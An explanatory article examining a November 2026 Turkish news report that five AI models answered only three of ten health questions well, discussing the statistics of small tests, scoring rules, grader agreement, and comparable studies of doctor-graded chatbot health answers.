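# The Turkish test of five AI models on ten health questions, November 2026

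## What Kılınç reported and what is known of the test

On 13 November 2026 the Turkish news agency DHA reported on a small test of AI health advice. Prof. Oğuz Kılınç, a specialist in chest diseases and tuberculosis at the medical faculty of İzmir University of Economics, and a colleague from Dokuz Eylül University had put ten health questions to five AI language models. Kılınç said the models answered only three of the ten "correctly and effectively".

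A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to typed questions. Most people use one through a chatbot, which combines a language model with instructions and settings from the company that offers it, and sometimes a web search. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines and laboratory results, often before they see a doctor and sometimes instead of seeing one, so the quality of the answers matters in practice. Researchers have tried to measure that quality in several ways, and the İzmir test is a late and very small addition to their work.

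The İzmir test appears to be an expert-graded test, in which doctors read a model's written answers to a fixed set of questions and judge them. Graders may go by their own judgement or use a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain or avoid. Under a rubric for a question about a child's fever, an answer might gain a point for asking the child's age and lose one for recommending aspirin. A benchmark is a large fixed set of questions or cases with a defined scoring method, which researchers use to compare models.

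Some tests use a vignette instead of a plain question. A vignette is a short description of an invented or anonymised patient, such as a 61-year-old man who has had chest pressure for half an hour and feels sick. Vignettes are useful for studying triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where. A chatbot that tells this man to book an appointment for next week has under-triaged him, meaning its advice is less urgent than his case requires.

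### The wire story

Three Turkish outlets ran the news within about an hour of each other. Son Dakika (2026), a news site that credits the story to DHA, reported in a two-sentence summary the score of three out of ten, Kılınç's plan to present the work in March at the congress of the Turkish Thoracic Society, and a warning that trusting AI in an emergency could have serious consequences. Haberler (2026) had posted its version a minute earlier with the same photograph. Its summary also mentions the colleague from Dokuz Eylül University, without a name, and gives a more specific warning that AI can steer a user towards waiting in an emergency. Yeni Akit's *Araştırmada ürküten sonuç! Sağlığını yapay zekaya teslim eden hapı yuttu* (2026) also carries the DHA byline and opens with Kılınç's post and speciality. The three reports amount to one source, so the repetition adds nothing to the evidence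 for the score.

The warning about emergencies, a claim about under-triage, is the most serious part of the story. The two summaries don't make clear whether it was a finding of the test. One of the ten questions may have described an emergency, and one or more of the models may have advised the user to wait. Kılınç may instead have been speaking from general clinical experience about what a chatbot could do. Other researchers have studied emergency advice directly, with many more cases.

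### Five models, one score

If each of the five models answered all ten questions, the two doctors had fifty answers to judge, yet the result is a single number out of ten. Somebody must have applied a rule to get from fifty verdicts to three questions, but the summaries do not include it, and the wording in Son Dakika and Haberler does not make it clear. Son Dakika reported that the five models answered only three of the ten questions correctly and effectively, while Haberler reported that only three of the ten questions put to the models got a correct and effective answer.

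The rule for counting a question as a success greatly affects how many of the fifty answers could have been good, given a score of "three out of ten". If all five models had to get a question right, the three successful questions account for 15 good answers. The other seven could each have had up to four, for a total of as many as 43. If one good answer from any model was enough, the seven failed questions had no good answers, and the total cannot exceed 15.

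| A question counts as a success if | Good answers among the fifty | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| at least one model answers it well | 3 to 15 | 6% to 30% |
| at least three models answer it well | 9 to 29 | 18% to 58% |
| all five models answer it well | 15 to 43 | 30% to 86% |

A simpler possibility is that three was the models' average score, or that each model got three. Either would mean exactly 15 good answers out of 50, or 30%. Most readers may take the sentence this way, and they may be right. But the reported result is also compatible with models answering well as little as 6% or as much as 86% of the time, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a chatbot. The result also doesn't show whether one of the five models was much better than the rest.

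### From "three of ten" to "70%"

Son Dakika's headline inverted the score: "Sağlık sorularının yüzde 70'inde doğru yanıt yok", or "no correct answer to 70 percent of health questions". The percentage is correct, since seven of ten is 70%, but the headline claims more than Kılınç's reported statement in the summary beneath it.

Kılınç's standard required an answer to be both correct and effective. For example, a chatbot might tell a person who has been coughing up small amounts of blood for a month that the causes range from bronchitis to cancer and that many cases turn out to be harmless. That is true, but it is a poor answer because it doesn't tell the person to see a doctor promptly, and a chest physician could reasonably mark it as correct but not effective. Any number of the seven questions that failed in İzmir, from none to all, could have failed in this way, although the headline implies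 that none did.

"No correct answer" also implies a particular way of combining the models' results. Read literally, it means that on seven questions none of the five models was right, which is the first row of the table and the harshest reading. The phrase "health questions", with no mention of ten, suggests health questions in general, and the percentage adds to this impression because people seldom use percentages for a set of ten. Questions that two doctors chose to probe known weak spots would produce a lower score from the same models than a fair sample of what patients ask. Even a fair sample of ten would give only a rough estimate of the general rate.

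Of the other two headlines, Haberler's kept the count but dropped "effective". Haberler also wrote as though a single AI had taken the test and "answered only 3 of 10 questions correctly". Yeni Akit gave no figure in its headline. It called the result frightening and said that anyone who entrusts their health to AI "hapı yuttu" (literally "has swallowed the pill"), a Turkish idiom for being done for.

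English-language coverage of a larger study shows a similar shift in wording. BMJ's press release *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reported that half of the answers in an audit of five chatbots, published in the journal BMJ Open, were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The headline of Eickhoff's (2026) article, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, called that half "wrong". An answer that leaves out an important caution may be somewhat problematic without containing a false statement. The BMJ Open audit shows how many answers received each grade, whereas the only result available so far from the İzmir test is the phrase "correctly and effectively".

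### Details still missing

Kılınç and his colleague presumably know all of the following, and may have told the agency some of it. None of it is in the published summaries:

- Which five models they tested, in which versions, and when. Companies replace their models several times a year, and the free version of a chatbot often runs on a weaker model than the paid one.
- What the ten questions were and who chose them. Kılınç's speciality might suggest lung disease, but the summaries mention only health.
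- Whether the questions were in Turkish or English, and whether they were in a patient's words or a doctor's.
- Whether the models could search the web. A model without search answers from its training alone and can miss a recent change in guidelines.
- Whether each question went in once or several times. The same model can answer the same question differently on a second try.
- Who graded the answers, and whether the graders knew which model had written which.
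- What counted as "correct" and what counted as "effective", and whether there was a rubric.
- How the verdicts on five models became one score.
- Whether any doctor answered the same ten questions under the same standard. Without that comparison, three out of ten could reflect weak models or a very strict marker.

The type of model matters as well as its age. Karan (2026), in *Hekimin Dijital Alet Çantası*, an article in the Istanbul Medical Chamber's magazine, distinguishes general-purpose language models, which draw on the open internet, from specialised clinical tools, which use only evidence-based material approved by experts. Karan considers general-purpose models excellent for literature searches and academic writing but dangerous at the bedside, because they can produce false facts and invented references. A score of three out of ten from five general-purpose chatbots would fit that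 view. The same score from specialised tools would be much more surprising, and more worrying for doctors who rely on them. DHA's phrase "language models" makes general-purpose chatbots more likely but doesn't rule out specialised tools.

It is reasonable to expect this much from a news report. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a short news item from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, names all five chatbots in the BMJ Open audit (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). It also gives the month of the test, February 2025, and the five subjects of the questions: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. A reader can therefore tell that the audit measured products that are now almost two years old, and that the internet is full of bad advice on several of its subjects. Nobody can yet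 tell how old the products in the İzmir test are, or whether its questions covered subjects of that kind.

### The congress in March

The planned presentation is the best chance of filling these gaps. Since the story appeared in November 2026 and described the presentation as upcoming, "March" must mean March 2027. The timing of the society's previous congress is consistent with this. The Turkish Thoracic Society (Türk Toraks Derneği, 2026) held its 29th annual congress in Antalya from 8 to 12 April 2026, and that congress's website already lists a president for the 30th.

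A place on the programme is not in itself a strong endorsement of a study, but the society does publish abstracts, the short summaries that researchers submit to present their work. Türk Toraks Derneği's *Tartismali Poster Bildiri Kitabi*, a book of poster abstracts from the 2025 congress, lists the authors' names and departments, followed by the background and aim of each study. A similar entry for the İzmir test would identify the colleague from Dokuz Eylül University and have room for the names of the five models, the dates and the scoring rule. It would probably not have room for the ten questions and fifty answers, which other doctors would need in order to grade the answers themselves and see whether they also arrive at three.

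## How much three right answers out of ten can show

A score on ten questions is an estimate of the share of all such questions that the models would answer well. The score can change a lot depending on which questions happen to be chosen. A model that answers half of all such questions well would still score three or lower on about one in six sets of ten questions.

### The range around 30%

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. The usual level is 95%: someone who repeated the test many times with fresh questions, and calculated the interval each time, would capture the true rate in about 95% of cases. For a count of successes in a small test, a good choice is the interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

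$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share (0.3), n is the number of questions (10) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The first two terms on top add up to 0.492, the part after the ± sign is 0.343, and the bottom is 1.384. The lower limit is (0.492 − 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11%, and the upper limit is (0.492 + 0.343) / 1.384, or about 60%. The failure rate could then be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, a range that includes both the 70% in the Turkish headline and much lower rates such as 45%.

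Many reports on language models use a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For three out of ten it gives 2% to 58%. For zero out of ten it gives an interval of no width, as if ten failures proved that a model always fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked several formulas on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true rate. The simple formula's "95%" intervals missed that rate too often, and even with 100 questions they contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For three out of ten the Bayesian interval is 11% to 61%, so the choice between the two hardly matters here.

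The range is wide, but the models' true pass rate on questions like Kılınç's was almost certainly far below 80%, whatever he counted as a pass. If the rate were 80%, a score of three or lower would occur less than once in a thousand tests. A much narrower range would require many more questions. For example, 30 passes out of 100 would give a range of 22% to 40%.

### Why five models do not turn ten questions into fifty

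If each of the five models answered every question, there were fifty answers, but they were not fifty independent results, because the models answered the same ten questions. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if one gets a question about an obscure drug interaction wrong, others are likely to get it wrong too, and their wrong answers add little new information. Putting 50 into the formula instead of 10 would therefore make the range too narrow. Fifteen good answers out of fifty would give a range of 19% to 44%.

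Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which overlap between answers shrinks a sample:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of models, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. ρ is 0 if one model's failure on a question doesn't help predict whether the others fail, and 1 if all of them fail on exactly the same questions. With five models and an assumed ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Fifty answers then give about as much information as 15 independent ones (50 / 3.4), and the range around 30% is 13% to 55%, not much narrower than with ten answers.

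The value of 0.6 is probably somewhat high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the same formula, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and five models would be worth about 2. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 more recent models on two sets of exam-style questions, with somewhat higher values for models from the same company. At 0.39, the fifty İzmir answers would be worth about 20 independent ones, giving a range of 14% to 52%.

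There are also reasons to expect a higher correlation in a test like the one in İzmir. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. (This 60% is not a value of ρ, and its match with the 0.6 above is a coincidence.) The format of the questions may matter too. When Chen gave models difficult science questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. Chen attributes these shared failures to the open format, which patients also use when they ask questions.

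Determining the value for İzmir would require the fifty individual verdicts. But under the formula, ten questions can't be worth more than 10/ρ independent answers, however many models are tested. That limit is about 17 at a correlation of 0.6 and 26 at 0.39. Testing fifty models instead of five would barely have narrowed the range, while asking fifty questions would have narrowed it a lot. Ten questions can be worth fewer than ten independent ones if they overlap, for example if three concern the same inhaler.

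### How the counting rule changes the score

The fifty-answer calculation applies only if "three out of ten" is an average over the five models. If the doctors gave each question a single verdict, they had ten results, and the rule they used to reach each verdict matters more than any of the statistics above.

Suppose that each model is right 80% of the time and that the models' errors are independent. The probability that all five are right on a given question is then 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the probability that at least three are right is 94%. The same answers would therefore score about three out of ten if all five models had to be right, and about nine out of ten if only a majority did.

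Since real models share many of their errors, the table adds a second case. In it, the models all succeed or fail together on 60% of the questions and independently on the rest, so ρ is 0.6. Each model is still right 80% of the time.

| A question counts as answered if | Independent models | Models with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| all five are right | 33% | 61% |
| at least three are right | 94% | 86% |
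| at least one is right | over 99% | 88% |
| (average of the five models) | 80% | 80% |

Shared errors make the scores under the rules more similar, but the first two still differ by 25 points. The same calculation can also estimate how often each model was right from a score of 30%. If all five models had to be right, each was right about 79% of the time with independent errors, or 48% with shared ones. If a majority had to be right, each was right 35% to 39% of the time. If one right answer was enough, each was right 7% to 14% of the time.

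Kılınç's rule is unknown because neither Son Dakika nor Haberler reported one, but some rules are more plausible than others. Read literally, the headline means that all five models failed on the same 70% of the questions. In Chen's two sets of exam-style questions, all 15 models failed together on about 3%. Health questions marked by a specialist are a different task, but the gap between 3% and 70% is so large that the literal reading could be right only if the questions were extraordinarily hard or the marker was very strict.

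In a Turkish study, *AI performance in emergency medicine fellowship examination*, Şan, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025) tested four models on three separate days with the same 60 multiple-choice questions, taken from Türkiye's first subspecialty exam in emergency medicine. The scores depended on how many of the three answers to a question had to be right. Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 80% if all three had to be right, 91.7% if two did, and 95% if one was enough. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 76.7%, 85% and 91.7%. The paper calls the strictest version "overall accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for the plain average. Gemini's plain average was 89%, or 160 right answers out of 180. The models are now old, but the arithmetic would work the same way on new ones.

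### "Correct and effective"

Requiring answers to be both correct and effective lowers a score in a similar way. If 60% of the answers are correct, and half of those are also effective, then 30% pass. Of the rest, 40% contain an error and 30% are correct but don't help the person enough. The unhelpful answers may still do harm, but to fix them a model needs to learn what to put first rather than gain the better knowledge it needs to fix errors.

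The double standard and the counting rule can also lower the score together. Suppose five models each answer correctly 90% of the time, and seven in eight of their correct answers are effective. Each model then passes on 79% of questions. If all five have to pass and their errors are independent, the score is 30%. So a result of three out of ten is compatible, at the extreme, with models that answer correctly 90% of the time. Independent errors are a generous assumption, and nothing suggests that this happened in İzmir, but the published score doesn't rule it out.

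### Who chose the questions

Every range above depends on the ten questions being a random draw from the questions of interest. If a specialist picked them, the confidence interval describes only the kind of question that specialist would pick.

Suppose chatbots answer 90% of everyday health questions well but only 30% of hard ones, and one in ten of the public's questions is hard. Their overall rate is then 84% (0.9 × 90% plus 0.1 × 30%). A chest physician who writes ten hard questions to probe their limits will probably see about three good answers. That result is accurate for hard questions, but a newspaper reader who wants to know how often chatbots answer the public's questions well needs the 84%.

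The mix of questions can matter more than the choice of model. *Differential performance of large language models in advanced cardiac life support assessment* reports a test of 50 questions on resuscitation, in which DeepSeek R1 answered all 29 knowledge questions correctly and none of the 12 that included an image. If the test had used only ten of those 50 questions, the model could have scored anywhere from zero to ten, depending on which were chosen.

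It is still reasonable to test hard questions. A doctor may care most about the rare question on which a bad answer could kill someone, and a random sample of ten would probably miss it. To estimate the general rate of right answers, a researcher has to draw questions at random from a source such as a log of what people really typed. The questions should keep their original wording, because a doctor who rewrites a question tends to include the details that matter and leave out the ones that don't.

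### Two graders and repeated runs

"Effective" is a matter of judgement, so two doctors will sometimes disagree. Suppose two graders mark the same ten questions. They agree that three pass and five fail, and each passes a different one of the other two. Each grader has passed four questions, but the published score could be three (if both must agree), four (if it uses either grader alone or the average) or five (if one vote is enough).

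The two graders agree on eight questions out of ten, which sounds good, but they would often agree by luck. If each passes 40% of questions at random, they both pass a question 16% of the time and both fail it 36% of the time, so they agree on 52% without looking at the answers. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that takes out this share:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

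Kappa compares the agreement observed between two doctors (p_o) with the agreement expected from luck (p_e). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than luck. Şan and colleagues class values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate. With a moderate kappa, a different pair of doctors could easily give a score one or two points higher or lower. A written rubric helps, as does hiding the model's name from the graders, since a doctor who distrusts a chatbot may mark it more harshly.

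Models also disagree with themselves, because a chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness. In the emergency-medicine exam, between 4 and 9 of the 60 questions, depending on the model, got a mixture of right and wrong answers over the three days. At that rate a ten-question test contains about one question whose verdict depends on the day. Gemini's verdicts from any two days matched 90% of the time, yet its kappa was only 0.49, because a model that is usually right will usually match itself by luck. (Şan and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more sets of verdicts.)

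In a large test, most of this variation cancels out. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of China's national nursing exam, tested four models twice on 237 questions, and their total scores changed by only one to three percentage points. Scores on smaller parts of the exam varied more. DeepSeek V3 got 105 of the 119 questions on professional practice right the first time and 96 the second, a drop of nearly eight percentage points. On a ten-question test, one changed verdict moves the score by ten percentage points.

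### No doctor and no search engine for comparison

People who have neither a chatbot nor a specialist to ask may search the web, ask a relative or wait three weeks for an appointment. A family doctor who answers in two minutes between patients might not get full marks for effectiveness either.

Adding a comparison group would be of limited help with only ten questions. Suppose a group of doctors had passed eight, including the three that the models passed. The doctors would then have done better on five questions and the models on none. If the two groups were equally good, each of those five questions would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same group one time in 16. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the probability of such a result by chance is below one in 20, so even eight against three would narrowly miss that threshold.

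Small numbers of questions also make it hard to compare models. On the 60 questions of the Turkish exam, the four models scored between 76.7% and 90% on the strictest count. A test across all four found no significant difference, although a direct comparison of the best and the worst did. Şan and colleagues couldn't compare the models with human candidates because the exam authority had not yet published an analysis of the results. If the İzmir presentation ranks the five models on ten questions each, a gap of two or three questions will mean very little.

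### What a small test can still reveal

A test of ten questions can be a good way to find a fault, though it gives a poor estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong. For example, someone with sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf after a long flight may have a blood clot in the lung. If a chatbot tells that person to rest at home, the answer proves that it can give such advice. A doctor can see the danger from one answer, and the company that runs the chatbot can start work on the fault at once. Other researchers can then write fifty variations of the question and measure how often the fault occurs.

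Small tests find common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If one answer in five has a particular fault, ten answers will include at least one example 89% of the time. If the fault affects one answer in a hundred, the chance drops to about 10%. Fifty answers from five models would raise it to about 40%, or less if the models share their errors.

For a test used this way, the text of the failed answers is more useful than the score, because other doctors can read the answers and judge how dangerous they are. Finding no dangerous answers would be much weaker evidence, because even with none in ten, Wilson's interval for the true rate of dangerous answers runs from 0% to 28%.

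## Other studies in which doctors graded chatbot answers

Several research teams have asked doctors to grade chatbot answers to far more than ten questions and published their methods. Depending on the study and the model, about 3% to 90% of the answers failed. Much of that range comes from differences in what the graders counted as a failure, but the wording of the questions and the age of the models also matter.

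### Chest medicine

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about lung health to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. Their paper, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, came out nine days before the DHA story. A hundred of the questions came from public patient enquiries, and the team's experts wrote the other fifty. A third of the 150 were low-risk, a third needed a doctor within three days, and a third described emergencies. Before testing, a panel of five clinicians wrote a rubric for each question. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third physician settled disagreements.

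An answer passed as "clinically acceptable" if it had at most minor omissions, contained no major error, named every essential warning sign and didn't recommend less urgent care than the rubric allowed. This is a demanding standard, similar in spirit to "correct and effective". ChatGPT-5.5 passed on 88.0% of the questions, Gemini on 81.3% and Grok on 74.0%. When the team asked all 150 questions again about ten days later, each score fell by two percentage points or less.

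The three models passed on 18, 17 and 16 of 20 questions about asthma, and on 17, 16 and 15 of 20 about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that smoking often causes. With so few questions, the difference between the two diseases is too small to be meaningful. Tuberculosis, which is part of Kılınç's speciality, had no category of its own. All three models did worst on acute symptoms and emergencies, with pass rates of 77%, 67% and 57%.

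These results are hard to reconcile with a score of three out of ten. If the İzmir models had passed at Grok's overall rate of 74%, a model would score three or lower on ten questions in fewer than one in 200 tests. Even at Grok's rate on emergencies, it would do so in only about one in twelve tests.

Counting a question as passed only when every model passes it doesn't fully explain the low İzmir score. Xiao and colleagues compared their three models using Cochran's Q, which depends partly on how often the models fail on the same questions. Its published value (22.07) implies that between 102 and 111 of the 150 questions, or 68% to 74%, were passed by all three models. Adding two more models would lower that share, but probably not to 30% unless they were much weaker. So if the İzmir score wasn't bad luck, the İzmir questions were probably harder, the graders stricter or some of the models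 worse.

### Everyday questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) deliberately tested chatbots on questions that lack details a rubric-writer would want, as patients' questions often do. They gathered 222 questions from search-engine suggestions, such as "How do you treat white patches?" and "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" Between September and December 2024, they typed each one, with nothing added, into Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 (a few Llama answers came from version 3.0).

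Fifteen doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, with each question assigned to one doctor. To pass, an answer had to be as good as one a qualified specialist would write to the patient. The doctors found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They judged an answer unsafe if a patient who followed it could come to harm, which was the case for 5.0% of Claude's answers and just over 13% each of GPT-4o's and Llama's.

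The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information. All four chatbots failed on what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, because none considered that the likely causes early in pregnancy differ from those near the end. Several answers recommended water for children without warning that it can kill a young baby. Gemini said that a mother with herpes could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby, who could die of the infection.

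Other marks were strict. GPT-4o's answer about a child who had swallowed a penny advised the parent to stay calm, watch the child and call a paediatrician. The grader objected that the child might have swallowed something else, such as a button battery, which doctors must remove urgently. Another doctor might have passed that answer, but each question had only one grader.

The study also shows what the counting rule can do to real health answers. On average, the four chatbots gave acceptable answers 69% of the time. All four gave an acceptable answer to 80 of the 222 questions, and all four failed on nine. The same 888 answers could therefore have produced any of these headline scores:

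| A question counts as answered if | Score |
|---|---|
| all four chatbots answer it acceptably | 36% |
| at least one does | 96% |
| (average of the four chatbots) | 69% |

Under the all-must-pass rule, nearly half of random sets of ten questions would score three or lower, even though each chatbot alone answered 57% to 78% of the questions acceptably. The rule is therefore a realistic explanation for the İzmir score, at least for models as uneven as these. All four chatbots failed together on only 4% of the questions, which makes the literal reading of Son Dakika's headline look even less likely.

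Chatbots failed on different questions more often than one might expect. The correlation between two chatbots' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.38, slightly below the averages that Kohli and Chen measured on other tasks. In the newer respiratory study, the failures overlapped much more, so the harsh rule has little effect there.

Draelos and colleagues estimate that chatbots give over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. They multiply the lowest unsafe rate, 5%, by the 43 million people who ask a chatbot a medical question at least monthly. This counts one question per person, which is surely too few, and assumes that real questions are as risky as the 222 in the test, though nobody knows whether they are. Draelos and colleagues also expect doctors to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but acknowledge that the real rate is unknown.

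### The 24% figure

People may type different things into a chatbot than into a search engine. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long competition in autumn 2024 in which 34 students and staff at Pennsylvania State University wrote their own prompts about real or imagined complaints. They submitted 212 answers from ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves and rated each one from 0 to 5 for validity and for harm.

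The physicians rated 76.2% of the answers as accurate. Two years after the competition, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) presented the remaining 24% as the error rate of "current models".

An answer counted as accurate in this study if its validity score was at least 3, labeled "average" on the scale. The physicians gave 34% of the answers a 4 and 22% a 5. With a threshold of 4 ("high"), only 56% would have counted as accurate, and the failure rate in the headline could have been 44%.

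The harm ratings are even harder to interpret. About a third of the answers scored 3 or more for harm, a higher share than was rated "unsafe" for any chatbot in the Draelos study. But the organisers had promised $1,000 to the participant whose entries got the highest harm ratings, so some people had a reason to try to get dangerous advice, though eight prizes for the best answers encouraged the opposite. The comparison between models is also weak, since only 26 answers came from ChatGPT-4o and six from Llama.

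Penn State's own summary, *Calling Doctor GPT*, puts the chatbots' error rate at roughly double that of human physicians. No doctor answered the 212 prompts, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Mingole and colleagues also tried to improve the models by letting them search a medical school's curriculum before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A panel of seven doctors and medical students preferred the plain versions of Gemini and Llama, and had no clear preference between the two versions of the ChatGPT models. Access to good texts doesn't automatically improve a model's answers, though Karan's distinction between general models and specialised tools that draw on approved sources may still be sound.

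### Questions that invite bad answers

The BMJ Open audit produced the worst result of the larger studies, and its questions were the most adversarial. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers picked five subjects on which misinformation is common and designed the prompts to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives as examples whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has benefits, so a chatbot has to contradict the user to answer it well.

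Each of the five chatbots answered 50 prompts. Experts graded 30% of the 250 answers as somewhat problematic and 20% as highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if the person followed it without professional guidance. The graders also looked for false balance, where an answer gives scientific and unscientific claims equal weight.

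The form of the prompt made a large difference. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The rest came from closed prompts, which often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

The published accounts disagree about how many of Grok's answers were highly problematic. BMJ Group reports 29 of 50 (58%), while Eickhoff reports that 58% were problematic to any degree, followed by 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Eickhoff's version is more plausible because BMJ Group also reports that the five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. They would have differed sharply if Grok alone had given 29 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers from all five.

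### Wrong, incomplete, unsafe or badly sourced

The respiratory study shows most clearly how much the definition of failure matters, because Xiao and colleagues graded the same answers in several ways:

| What counts as a failure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| not clinically acceptable | 12.0% | 18.7% | 26.0% |
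| anything less than fully accurate and complete | 35.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% |

The strictest standard raises ChatGPT-5.5's failure rate from under 3% to 35% on the same answers. The choice of standard matters more here than the choice of model. On a ten-question test, a model with almost no major errors would score six or seven under the strictest standard.

An older study of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels, shows an even wider gap between the share of answers that weren't completely correct and the share that were wrong. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, only 18.2% of GPT-4o's answers were completely correct, a lower score than the one from İzmir. Another 67.1% were correct but inadequate, and the remaining 15% or so contained wrong information. Of Claude 3.5's answers, 51.1% were completely correct, 40.4%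 were correct but inadequate, and about 9% were wrong. A newspaper could have reported that GPT-4o failed on 82% of questions, and most readers would have thought this meant it gave false answers.

The İzmir score could reflect the same pattern, since doctors who require a complete answer can fail most of a model's answers while finding few errors in them.

Poor answers are also much more common than dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on eleven questions about a wrist injury, which makes it about the same size as the İzmir test. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none was potentially harmful. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* asked five models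 20 questions each. None of the 100 answers was harmful or contradicted the guidelines, but Gemini averaged only 1.49 out of 3 for agreement with them, partly because it left out key information, while ChatGPT averaged 2.63. Paola (2026), in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info*, reports that answers from Copilot and Gemini to questions about medicines were "typically suboptimal", but that most carried a low risk of harm.

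This is some comfort, but the studies are small, and several cover subjects where a bad answer rarely kills anyone within hours. In the respiratory study, where a third of the questions were about emergencies, every model made major safety errors.

A chatbot can give sound advice and still cite an article that doesn't exist. In the BMJ Open audit, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list, and the average list was 40% complete. Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested answers about a common skin condition and found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids invented references but leaves the reader with nothing to check.

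Results also vary between chatbots and between attempts with the same chatbot. In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, each chatbot was asked three times for scientific articles on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. Grok returned 30 valid articles out of 30 and ChatGPT returned 27. Perplexity returned nine, all in one of its three attempts, and Meta AI returned none.

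### The form of the question

Chatbots score highest on exam questions. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best version answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly. Unlike a patient's question about white patches, an exam question contains all the necessary facts and lists the right answer among the options.

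Chatbots can score much lower when questions don't come with answer options. University of Waterloo's *AI’s medical diagnostic skills still need a check-up* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o answered almost 100 questions from a medical licensing exam, rewritten as open questions that resembled a patient's concerns. Medical students judged only 37% of the answers correct, which is close to the İzmir score. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, the same model correctly answered 86.9% of 766 multiple-choice questions on internal medicine. The 50-point gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the format because the two sets of questions are different.

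The amount of detail also seems to matter. In the Penn State competition, specific prompts of 60 to 250 characters got more accurate answers. Nearly all the patient questions that Draelos and colleagues print are shorter than that. Xiao and colleagues excluded twelve candidate questions that contained too little clinical information, as well as questions that called for individual prescribing without enough context. This filter made their test fairer to the models but less like the questions people really ask. It may explain part of the difference between their failure rates (12% to 26%) and those of Draelos and colleagues (22% to 43%).

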